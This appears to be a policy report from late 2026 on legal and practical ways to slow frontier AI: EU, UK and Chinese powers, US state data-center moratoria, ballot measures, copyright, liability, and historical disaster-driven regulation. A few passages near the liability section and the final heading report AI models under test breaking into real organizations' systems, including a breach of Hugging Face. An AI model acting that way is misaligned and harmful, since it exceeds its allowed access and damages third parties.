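The European Commission has a clearer power over releases than the US president does. Since August 2026, it has been able to use Article 93 of the EU AI Act to require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The article refers to a "request", but a company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

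Article 93 of the AI Act has no fixed time limit, so a model could stay off the European market for years. But the Act does not apply to research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission cannot use it to stop a training run, even one in Europe.

British ministers could probably halt AI training under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets the government make emergency regulations banning specified activities if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The emergency must have happened, be under way or be about to happen, and existing laws must be inadequate or too slow. The regulations lapse after 30 days unless the government makes new ones, and Parliament must approve them within seven days of receiving them. Courts can strike them down.

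A general worry about future models would not meet this test. A spreading cyberattack by a model might, and ministers could then order Google DeepMind to stop related training in Britain, though they could not stop its work in other countries. No British government has used these powers, even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

China's written AI rules also focus on public release. Under measures in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public may need a security assessment, and regulators can order them to suspend a service for serious violations. The measures exclude research that a company does not offer to the public.

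But Chinese officials have many other ways to stop a company, through licenses, security reviews and direct instructions. In July 2021 China's internet regulator ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi during a cybersecurity review, and Didi could not resume registering new users until January 2023. Companies can sue government agencies, but Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and would be very unlikely to overturn a national security decision by its leaders. If Xi decided to halt training, he would have little difficulty enforcing it against China's large developers.

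### Which powers could stop a release or a training run

An American president can already stop a release for weeks. The June order did so on a disputed legal theory, and a similar order might last for months if a court let it stand during a lawsuit. Such an order works best against a company that, like Anthropic, cannot separate foreign users from American ones, because a developer that verified its users' nationality could keep serving Americans. An export letter of this kind would also do little once a developer had published a model's weights, since people around the world could already have copies.

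Stopping training for more than a few weeks would be much harder. The Defense Production Act offers the best legal argument, but only if the government needs the chips or electricity for defense. Section 706 applies only during war or the threat of war. A president could use IEEPA to restrict foreign supplies for years, but not to restrict most of what an American developer does at home. A president who wanted to halt training across the industry because the models themselves were dangerous would need a new law to do it with any confidence. Britain could impose a halt in a severe emergency and renew it every month, but only within its own borders. Of the governments considered here, probably only China's could stop its leading developers from training for as long as it wished.

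## Slowing AI through power, permits, copyright and liability

State and local officials can delay a data center with their ordinary powers over zoning, pollution and electricity, without declaring an emergency or claiming that AI is dangerous. Authors and injured users can raise a developer's costs by suing it. These are all indirect ways to slow AI, and restrictions on data centers went the furthest of them in 2026, when two large states halted some approvals and voters in dozens of towns limited construction.

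### How power and permits limit training

A frontier training run needs a huge number of closely connected chips and the electricity to run them. By September, Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at its campus in Abilene, Texas. The research group Epoch AI puts their capacity at 618 megawatts, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*. For comparison, a large nuclear reactor produces about 1,000 megawatts, or one gigawatt (GW).

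Before building a data center, a developer usually needs suitable zoning, permits for air pollution and stormwater, and a connection to the grid. Officials can hold up any of these, but a halt to new approvals would come too late for many planned data centers. About half of the US capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction or has a roof, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). A halt that began in late 2026 would therefore mostly affect computing power available in 2028 and later.

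### State halts in New York and Texas

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to impose a statewide data center moratorium. According to National Law Review's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, the order stops the state's environmental agency from issuing discretionary data center permits, which officials are free to refuse. Projects that need only local permits can go ahead, as can those whose state applications were complete by July 14. The order is therefore narrower than the one-year ban on new facilities of at least 50 megawatts that Coen (2026) describes in *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*. The halt lasts until the state finishes an environmental review, which Hochul expects to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline.

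Texas matters more for frontier AI because developers plan to build so much there. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center trying to connect to the state's main grid and paused approvals of new connections during the audit. On September 21 he extended the pause to environmental permits, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026). In October, environmental groups noticed that some construction permits were still getting through. The state's environmental agency said it had suspended those permits, and it shut down its automated filing system, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

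The halt to environmental permits lasted about eight weeks. The agency resumed normal reviews in mid-November, two weeks after Abbott lost his bid for reelection and before the grid operator had published its audit. One of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data center, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The pause on grid connections continued, with the audit due by December 10 and state utility regulators meeting a week later. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium when she takes office on January 19, which would last until the legislature passes new protections.

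In October, Oregon Governor Tina Kotek similarly asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls a de facto moratorium. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in the spring, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

### Local refusals and the ballot measures

Voters limited development in 40 of the 41 local data center measures they decided on November 3, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026). Including measures from earlier in the year, the count was 46 of 47 as of November 13, according to Ballotpedia's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). Four more votes were scheduled for December.

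Lower figures come from unfinished counts. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported on the morning after the election that 33 of 45 restrictive measures had passed, with six more on track to pass and no results yet from five places. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gives a higher figure of 44 restrictions approved, apparently taken from Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker that draws on county election offices and local news as well as Ballotpedia.

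Counting the measures that passed is misleading because a "yes" vote meant limits on data centers in 28 of the 41 measures and approval of them in the other 13. Voters passed 27 of the 28 restrictive measures and rejected all 13 that would have allowed or supported data centers. The industry's one victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a requirement for public hearings on large projects.

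These votes show how unpopular data centers are, but they blocked little of the capacity that frontier developers need. Only about 266,000 people voted on the measures, 77% of them for restrictions (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*). Ten of the year's measures were only advisory. State law also often protects vested rights, so a project with final approval can go ahead under the old rules (National Law Review, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026).

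Some local votes stop projects. Voters in Sunbury, Ohio, a city of fewer than 9,000 people, banned data centers above 25 megawatts, which blocked a $2 billion Amazon site, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. Many other towns chose the same limit, which the Abilene buildings exceed about 25 times over. But Amazon hadn't planned to start construction until 2028, so it has time to find another town.

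### How many months a state halt would cost

A halt in one state delays a project by the length of the pause or by the extra time it takes to build elsewhere, whichever is shorter:

delay = min(*P*, *S*)

Here *P* is the length of the pause and *S* is how much later an alternative site would open. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* counts 88.4 GW of planned capacity in Texas and 158.6 GW, or 41% of the national total, in the nine states whose governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause. The national total is therefore about 387 GW, and Texas has 23% of it.

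Suppose a developer's plans are spread across the country in the same proportions, and each pause lasts about 7.5 months, from January 19 until early September 2027. The times for opening a site elsewhere are invented for illustration.

| | Texas alone pauses | All nine states pause |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planned capacity affected | 23% | 41% |
| Extra time to open a site elsewhere | 3 months | 12 months |
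| Delay to each affected project | 3 months | 7.5 months |
| Average delay across all the developer's plans | 0.7 months | 3.1 months |

The average delay more than quadruples while the affected share less than doubles, because developers have fewer other places to build when many states pause at the same time. Both averages are probably too high, since they are calculated as if every planned project still needed approval. Rystad Energy estimates that only 16% of the capacity it expects developers to build still needs it.

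Rystad Energy forecasts that a Texas pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 GW of capacity, or 2.5% of the 121 GW it expects developers to add nationwide from 2027 to 2030. If the state pauses lasted another year, the country would have about 170 GW at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW. Rystad expects growth of around 24.5 GW a year by then, so the shortfall equals three to four months of growth. Ordinary construction delays have a larger effect, already pushing nearly a third of the capacity expected for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year.

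In August the research firm BloombergNEF gave a far higher estimate, warning that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The two firms were looking at different pauses, but much of the gap between their estimates probably depends on how many proposed projects are real. Developers have asked to connect 474 GW to the Texas grid, more than five times its record demand. The state's chief utility regulator said in June that much of that load would never arrive.

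All these figures cover data centers in general, including those that run existing models or have nothing to do with AI. A developer can prioritize training over other uses of its chips, so frontier development would probably be delayed less than total data center capacity is.

### Whether voters want slower AI or lower bills

Like the polls, most of the other evidence suggests that electric bills drive opposition to data centers. In Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, said that utility bills and data centers came up "almost every time" he talked to voters. A researcher at Ohio Northern University, whose October poll found 55% of Ohio adults opposed to data centers in their communities, told FOX 2 Detroit that worries about electric bills and the grid were equally strong in cities, suburbs and farming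 areas.

The rules also have little to do with AI. Most of the limits are in megawatts, and one Kansas measure bans for ten years any data center that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Such limits treat a data center that streams video the same as one that trains a frontier model. The rules are weaker evidence of what voters want than they seem, because a town that can refuse a building still has no power over what a company trains in another state. Someone who fears advanced AI may vote against a data center because it is the only part of the industry on the ballot.

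Rystad Energy found that most of the winning candidates for governor had campaigned on making data centers pay their grid costs, not on stopping them. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, wants a moratorium only until data centers use union labor, pay all their utility costs and supply their own energy. Some politicians who oppose data centers also want to slow AI itself. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to local data centers and also called for a pause on AI development, according to Crowell & Moring.

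If most opponents want lower bills, developers can buy their consent. New York has suggested that developers contribute $1 million per megawatt to their host communities, according to National Law Review's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* (2026). For a one-gigawatt campus, that would be $1 billion, a small addition to the tens of billions the buildings and chips cost.

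The Senate is already considering a bargain of this kind. On November 9, six days after the election, it voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, whose sponsors include Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican. The bill would change federal permitting and direct the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to protect other customers from data centers' energy and transmission costs. Faster federal permits would help developers build power plants and lines, and lower electricity bills might weaken local opposition, so the bill could speed up AI while addressing voters' main complaint. It still has to go through amendments and a final vote. Even if passed, it would not by itself lift a halt to state permits.

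### Copyright

Developers train models on copies of books, articles and other works, mostly without the owners' permission. US law allows some unlicensed copying as "fair use", which courts judge partly by whether the copying serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. If training is not fair use, a developer has to pay for the works or train without them. A court could in theory also order the developer to destroy a model, which would cause the longest delay because the developer would have to train a replacement.

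In 2025, federal trial judges issued three important rulings on this question.

| Case | Ruling | Importance for frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, February 2025 | Not fair use | Limited, because Ross had trained a legal search tool that competed with Thomson Reuters, not a generative model |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, June 2025 | Training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not | Developers can train on books they buy |
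| *Kadrey v. Meta*, June 2025 | Fair use, on the evidence the authors presented | The judge thought authors with better evidence of market harm could often win |

Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 works. Without a settlement, it risked damages of up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, or about $72 billion in total. Anthropic had to destroy its pirated files but could keep its models.

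For Anthropic at its present size, $1.5 billion is a minor cost, equal to about 12 days of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or two weeks of what it will owe SpaceXAI for computing power at full capacity. A permanent licensing bill would matter more. The formula used earlier for workplace rules assumes that training budgets double every year. By that formula, a developer that spent 5% of its training budget on licenses would reach any given level of computation about 27 days late. Licenses would have to take a quarter of the budget to cause a five-month delay.

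A developer could avoid some of this cost by training abroad, because copyright law generally applies where the copying happens. Japan has allowed most copying for AI training since 2019. In a British case, the photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training on its pictures, because Getty had no evidence that the training happened in Britain.

### Liability and insurance

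Liability law lets people sue whoever harmed them. It mostly affects releases, since a model usually has to reach users before it can hurt anyone. In July, however, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during an internal test. If developers had to pay for such harm, they would have a reason to slow down internal testing and training as well.

The best-known suits concern chatbots and young people. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's case against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead under product liability law. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. In August 2025 the parents of a California teenager sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging among other things that the company had cut safety testing short to release a model sooner. If courts accept that argument, developers will have to test longer before each release.

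Congress is considering wider liability rules for AI. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue over defective designs. After this year's breaches, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, and Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act. Both would let hacking victims sue the operators and developers of the AI agents involved, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. In the European Union, a 2024 directive extends strict product liability to software sold after December 9, 2026.

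Whether the threat of a lawsuit delays a release depends on what the company expects to save by waiting. An extra month of testing pays for itself if

Δ*p* × *D* > *m*

where Δ*p* is how much the testing reduces the chance of a judgment, *D* is the size of the judgment and *m* is the profit lost in that month. With a possible $10 billion judgment and $500 million of profit at stake, testing would have to cut the chance by more than five percentage points. Most single lawsuits are too small to justify that. A catastrophe could cause much more damage, but a company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does too little to discourage the worst risks.

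Insurance could have a stronger effect if developers needed it to operate. US law has required nuclear reactor operators to carry coverage since the 1950s. Under a similar rule for AI, an insurer could demand particular tests before covering a model, and a developer could not release a model that no insurer would cover. Large customers and lenders could also require insurance by contract.

Insurers have so far been reluctant to cover AI. In late 2025 several asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from their corporate policies. By then OpenAI had reportedly arranged coverage of up to $300 million, far less than the largest claims it could face. But a company worth more than a trillion dollars could pay claims itself, so a lack of insurance alone would not delay its next model. A start-up, however, could lose customers that require their suppliers to be insured.

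### Delay, relocation and the largest firms

Data center rules are the easiest of these to escape by moving, because they apply only where the data center is located. Liability is harder, since a developer that trains a model in another country can still face lawsuits wherever it has customers. Moving data centers abroad would weaken the US government's control over frontier training, which could make a later American halt less effective.

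Most of the costs fall more heavily on small companies. From January, Virginia will require data centers to sign up for 14 years of grid service and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, according to Rystad Energy. For one gigawatt that is up to $1.5 billion, which Amazon or Google can easily provide but most start-ups cannot. Rystad thinks such rules will affect speculative projects most, and it had already left many of those out of its forecast. Limits on new construction also raise the value of data centers that already have approval and power, so a company that secured its sites before 2026 may gain from a moratorium.

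The largest developers might therefore reach each new level of capability only a little later, with fewer competitors close behind. A smaller group could more easily agree to slow down together, but it would also have more money and more reason to lobby against any government attempt to force a slowdown.

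## Past disasters that changed technology law

Rules on power, permits, copyright and liability would probably delay frontier AI by weeks or months. Governments have restrained other technologies faster and more directly, usually after a disaster, though some equally shocking disasters have changed very little. In 1962 the US Congress rewrote drug law less than three months after most Americans first heard of thalidomide, and in 2011 Germany closed its oldest nuclear reactors within days of the Fukushima accident.

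### How a disaster becomes a law

The best-known explanation comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on US health and transportation policy for a book he published in 1984. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) sets out the three "streams" that he thought had to meet before policy could change much:

- **Problems:** Policymakers' attention shifts suddenly to one of the many problems competing for it.
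- **Policies:** Specialists develop a workable solution and revise it until others accept it, often over years.
- **Politics:** Policymakers have a motive and an opportunity to act, for example because the public mood has shifted or a new government has taken office.

A disaster can shift attention in a day, but writing a workable law and building support for it takes longer. Advocates therefore prepare a solution first and wait for a problem to attach it to. Kingdon used the term "policy window" for the brief period when the streams of problems, policies and politics can meet. Most windows close before anyone can use them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016).

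In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied the events that open these windows by comparing the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a *potential* focusing event as one that is sudden and rare, causes harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at the same time. He calls it "potential" because researchers can tell only afterwards how much attention it attracted, usually by looking at the next two years.

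Birkland originally thought such events clarified the causes of a problem. He revised that view in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) because people often attach their existing ideas to an event. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks, more than a year before a national commission began to investigate. Conservatives had wanted many of the act's provisions for years. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, people blamed guns, video games, parents and much else, while Congress concentrated on criminal penalties and school security funding, which it had the power to change.

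Opponents of change can try to slow the debate until attention fades and the drawbacks of acting become clearer. They can also dispute what the event means. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the nuclear industry argued that the plant's backup systems had prevented a disaster. The American industry was already in decline before the accident, though many people believe the accident ended its growth. By 1974 it had lost what Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) calls a "policy monopoly", a stable arrangement that controls how people define an issue and who decides it.

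### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 children worldwide. Two sources describe the main steps toward the 1962 American law: *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, an interview with the Food and Drug Administration's historian, and *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

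- **1959:** Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, began hearings on drug prices. A former drug company executive testified that some products simply did not work.
- **September 1960:** The FDA received an application to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, found the safety evidence inadequate and withheld approval.
- **1961:** Kefauver introduced a bill to control drug prices and strengthen regulation. The industry and the American Medical Association opposed it, and the White House did not support it.
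- **November 1961:** A German pediatrician linked thalidomide to the birth defects, and the drug came off the German market.
- **July 1962:** With the bill losing momentum, Kefauver and his staff gave the story of Kelsey's refusal to the *Washington Post*, which put it on the front page.
- **August 1962:** President John F. Kennedy warned Americans that they might have the drug at home.
- **October 1962:** Both chambers passed the bill unanimously on October 2, and Kennedy signed it eight days later.

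The discovery in Germany that thalidomide caused birth defects had little effect on American politics for about eight months, despite a few US news reports. Senator Kefauver's drug regulation bill revived when he connected thalidomide to it, which is close to what Kingdon's theory of policy windows predicts.

The law's best-known provision required companies to prove that a new drug works before selling it. This rule addressed what Kefauver had learned in his hearings, but it would not have prevented the harm, because thalidomide worked well as a sedative. The existing requirement to show safety, which Congress had adopted in 1938 after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, had already kept thalidomide off the US market.

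Other provisions were a response to thalidomide. The American company had given the drug to more than 1,200 doctors for trials, and they had given it to about 20,000 patients. According to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, the drug caused deformities in 17 infants born in the United States. The law tightened control of trials and required patients' informed consent. The disaster did not help every part of Kefauver's bill equally. According to *Orphans in the Market*, he had to give up most of his provisions on drug prices.

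The law probably slowed the introduction of new drugs. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new single drugs a year before the amendments and 15.7 a year in the following decade, a fall of about two-thirds. But the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, so the law cannot explain the whole decline.

Britain had many more thalidomide victims than the United States but legislated much more slowly. It set up a voluntary safety committee in 1963, and its main drug law, the Medicines Act 1968, took effect only in 1971, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*. British reformers had no bill like Kefauver's before Parliament, and the industry's cooperation with the voluntary committee made a law seem less urgent.

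### Germany after Fukushima

The German government was unusually vulnerable politically over nuclear power when the Fukushima accident began. In September 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition had extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years, undoing much of a 2002 phase-out law. In February 2011, five states led by opposition parties sued to stop the extension, according to a timeline by the German broadcaster DW.

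On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Three days later, under pressure from the opposition and the antinuclear movement, Merkel suspended the extension of German reactors' operating lives for three months (Global Issues' *Japan Atomic Woes Trigger Policy Review in Germany* (2011)). On March 15 she announced that the seven reactors opened before the end of 1980 would shut down during those three months. The government acted by decree because it had no agreement with the operators (Electricity Forum's *Germany shutting down pre-1980 reactors*). On March 27, Merkel's party lost power in Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for almost 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens.

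A government ethics commission then concluded that Germany could give up nuclear power within a decade, according to BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety. On June 30, 111 days after the accident, parliament passed the phase-out law by a large majority. The seven reactors and an eighth that was already offline never restarted, and the other nine had to close by the end of 2022. The government kept the last three running until April 15, 2023, because Russia's war in Ukraine had reduced gas supplies.

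German courts later found that the March 2011 order closing one company's plant was unlawful, but by then the new law had closed the plant permanently. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion in compensation for the phase-out.

Other countries kept their reactors after the same accident. France, which got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, ordered safety checks but kept its plants running. Britain's chief nuclear inspector found no reason to curtail operations, and the government kept planning new plants. China stopped approving new reactors on March 16, 2011, but continued building those already under construction and resumed approvals in October 2012. Associated Press (2011) noted that Germany's decision set it apart from other major industrialized nations.

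Germans learned little from the Fukushima accident about the risk of a tsunami in Germany. But the country had a phase-out law that its government could restore, a strong antinuclear movement and an election within weeks. It also got only a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*. The same policy would have cost France far more because it had no easy replacement for its reactors.

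### Two pauses in biology

Biologists paused some genetic research in 1974 even though no disaster had occurred. New recombinant DNA methods let them join genes from different organisms, and some feared that they might create bacteria that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. That July, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers worldwide to defer two kinds of experiments until they understood the risks better.

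In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research. They agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions that matched the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The next year Congress considered several bills to regulate the research, but scientists lobbied against them and none became law.

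The pause held for about seven months, as far as anyone knows. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public funding, and the scientists expected to restart soon. Almost no companies stood to lose money. Genentech, one of the first companies to use the methods, was founded in 1976.

The 2014 pause covered gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that may make them more infectious or deadly. In January 2012, influenza researchers had agreed to pause some of this work for 60 days, but that pause lasted a year. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH building. Nobody became ill, and neither incident involved gain-of-function research, but the incidents weakened confidence in laboratory safety.

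On October 17, 2014, the White House paused federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. NIH stopped 21 projects and later let ten of them continue. NIH lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, once the government had a process for reviewing risky proposals individually. The pause required no new law because agencies already controlled the money, but it did not bind private funders or foreign governments. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another pause on funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

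### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators did not ground the 737 MAX after the first crash. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned pilots about a possible fault but let the planes keep flying. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing 157.

China's regulator ordered the country's airlines to stop flying the model on March 11, ahead of other major regulators, and Indonesia followed the same day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union acted on March 12. Canada grounded the planes on March 13, citing satellite data that showed similarities between the two flights. The FAA had certified the aircraft and on March 12 still saw no basis for grounding it, but it followed Canada within hours. Boeing had defended the plane's safety until then,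 but recommended the grounding that day.

The FAA's order lasted 20 months, until November 2020. That December, Congress passed a law tightening aircraft certification as part of a large spending bill. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the model until January 2023.

The difference between the two crashes fits Kingdon's observation, repeated by Birkland, that people may dismiss one accident as a fluke, but two close together suggest a pattern. The order in which regulators acted also matters for a slowdown. The manufacturer's home government had the most technical information but also the closest relationship with the company, and it acted last among the major regulators.

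### Two disasters that produced little law

In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. In polls, about nine in ten Americans favored background checks for all gun buyers, and senators from both parties sponsored a bill to extend the checks. On April 17, 2013, the bill got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Opponents pointed out that wider checks would not have stopped the gunman, who used weapons his mother had bought legally.

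The remedy in the 1962 drug law also didn't match the harm, but by then few legislators wanted to vote against it. Gun owners' groups, by contrast, could still threaten senators with defeat. Some states tightened their laws, but Congress passed no major gun safety law until June 2022, a month after another school massacre, in Uvalde, Texas.

The explosion of the Deepwater Horizon rig on April 20, 2010, killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. In late May, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the moratorium on June 22 after companies that served the rigs sued, so the department issued a revised version on July 12. The department ended the halt early, on October 12, after Gulf Coast officials complained that it was costing the region jobs.

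After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, the House narrowly passed an offshore drilling safety bill that July, but the Senate never voted on it. The Interior Department did tighten its own rules. Congress had passed a major oil pollution law in August 1990, 17 months after the much smaller Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska. Legislators had already been debating oil spill liability for more than a decade, so the Exxon Valdez spill revived old proposals.

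### Which conditions recur

| Case | Visible victims | Clear cause | Measure already drafted | Position of industry or researchers | Available substitutes | How long the measure lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, United States | Thousands of children, mostly abroad | Yes | Yes, Kefauver's bill | Opposed it before the scandal | Other sedatives | Still in force, with amendments |
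| Fukushima, Germany | Evacuees in Japan | Yes, but a tsunami was unlikely in Germany | Yes, the 2002 phase-out | Operators opposed it | Coal, gas, renewables and imports | Permanent; last reactors closed in 2023 |
| Gain-of-function research | None | No, the accidents involved other work | No | Researchers divided | Safer experiments for some questions | 38 months |
| Boeing 737 MAX, United States | 346 dead | Not yet proven, but the crashes were similar | Not needed; the FAA could already ground planes | Boeing resisted until the last day | Other aircraft | 20 months |
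| Recombinant DNA | None | The danger was hypothetical | No | Scientists proposed the pause | Other experiments | About seven months, then safety rules |
| Sandy Hook | 26 dead | Disputed | Yes, on background checks | Gun groups opposed it | Sales could continue after a check | The federal bill failed |
| Deepwater Horizon | 11 dead, miles of oiled coast | Yes | No | Oil companies opposed it | Other oil, but few other local jobs | About four and a half months |

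The presence of visible victims does not distinguish the successes from the failures. Both biology pauses happened without any, while the push for federal gun control after Sandy Hook failed even though 20 of the victims were young children. Having a bill already drafted helped in 1962, when Congress tightened drug regulation, but was not enough to pass gun control in 2013.

When restrictions took effect, someone already had the power to impose them or enough votes to pass them, and most people could manage without the restricted activity. Airlines flew other planes, doctors prescribed other sedatives and biologists did other experiments. Deepwater Horizon shows that a government can impose a pause even when some of the people affected can't easily do without the activity, but that it may come under pressure to end the pause early.

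The speed of a measure also depended on its form. Regulators and funders with existing powers acted within days or months. The US drug law passed quickly because the bill was ready, while aviation reform took 21 months after the second crash. Frontier AI bills are already in draft, and users could keep using existing models during a training pause. But the White House and the largest developers have far more influence over whether a bill passes than the makers of thalidomide had in 1962.

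### Why famous cases overstate the effect

People tend to remember a disaster partly *because* a law followed, so well-known cases like these overstate how often disasters lead to law. Let *p* be the share of serious disasters that lead to a major law, *a* the chance that such a disaster becomes a famous example, and *b* the chance that a disaster without a law does. The share of famous disasters that led to a law is then

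*ap* ÷ [*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)]

Suppose only 10% of disasters lead to a law, and historians write about 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. Then half of the disasters they write about led to a law, five times the true rate. These numbers are invented, but famous cases will overstate the rate whenever disasters that led to laws are better remembered. Adding two disasters that led to no law to the table alerts readers to this bias but doesn't correct it, because those two are famous as well.

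A better test also counts forgotten disasters. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) studied 85 countries over eight years, comparing the frequency and severity of floods, storms and other natural hazards with each country's later progress on 22 measures to reduce disaster risk. It found no general link between worse disasters and better policy. If anything, countries with more frequent or severe disasters than usual improved slightly less.

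About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement, so a researcher could easily have found one that improved after a disaster. Chile improved, but Japan's policy barely changed after hazards of similar severity relative to its past. The study is limited as evidence about AI because governments rated their own progress, floods and storms have no industry to regulate, and the measures were gradual improvements in preparedness rather than restrictions on a technology. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that a bad enough accident reliably produces reform.

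Individual stories can also hide slower causes. Herder (2023), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, warns that focusing on one harmful drug can obscure problems at the regulator that predate the scandal and persist after the reform. The thalidomide story similarly makes a few months in 1962 look decisive, although Kefauver had by then spent more than two years collecting evidence and writing a bill.

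### Technologies that states compete over

None of the main cases involved a technology that a government thought would decide the balance of power between countries. The United States lost no military advantage to Germany by refusing thalidomide, and foreign companies had to meet the American standard to sell to Americans. Germany could buy electricity from France after closing its own reactors. Grounding the 737 MAX helped Boeing's European rival, Airbus, but passengers were already afraid of the plane and other countries had closed their airspace to it.

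A government that fears losing an AI race might instead conclude from an accident that it needs better models to defend itself. Secrecy makes this problem worse. While Western biologists openly debated recombinant DNA, the Soviet Union was building a secret biological weapons program that used genetic engineering.

Nuclear weapons testing is a closer comparison. On March 1, 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread fallout over a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, one of whom died that September. The accident had a clear cause and provoked an international outcry, but the first pause in testing did not begin until November 1958. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union kept to it for almost three years without a treaty. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, ending the pause.

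The partial test ban of August 1963 came more than nine years after the Castle Bravo accident. It allowed underground tests, which released much less of the fallout that had frightened the public, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing. After an AI accident, rival governments might likewise stop only the activity that caused visible harm and keep training more capable models.

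## The AI incidents of 2026 and the events that could force a pause

In 2026, AI models being tested broke into real organizations' systems. None of these incidents caused mass casualties, so the year is a rough test of whether a warning alone can cause a slowdown. As of early December, the incidents had contributed to new bills, investigations and voluntary pauses, but not to any binding federal law.

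### The July breach and similar cases

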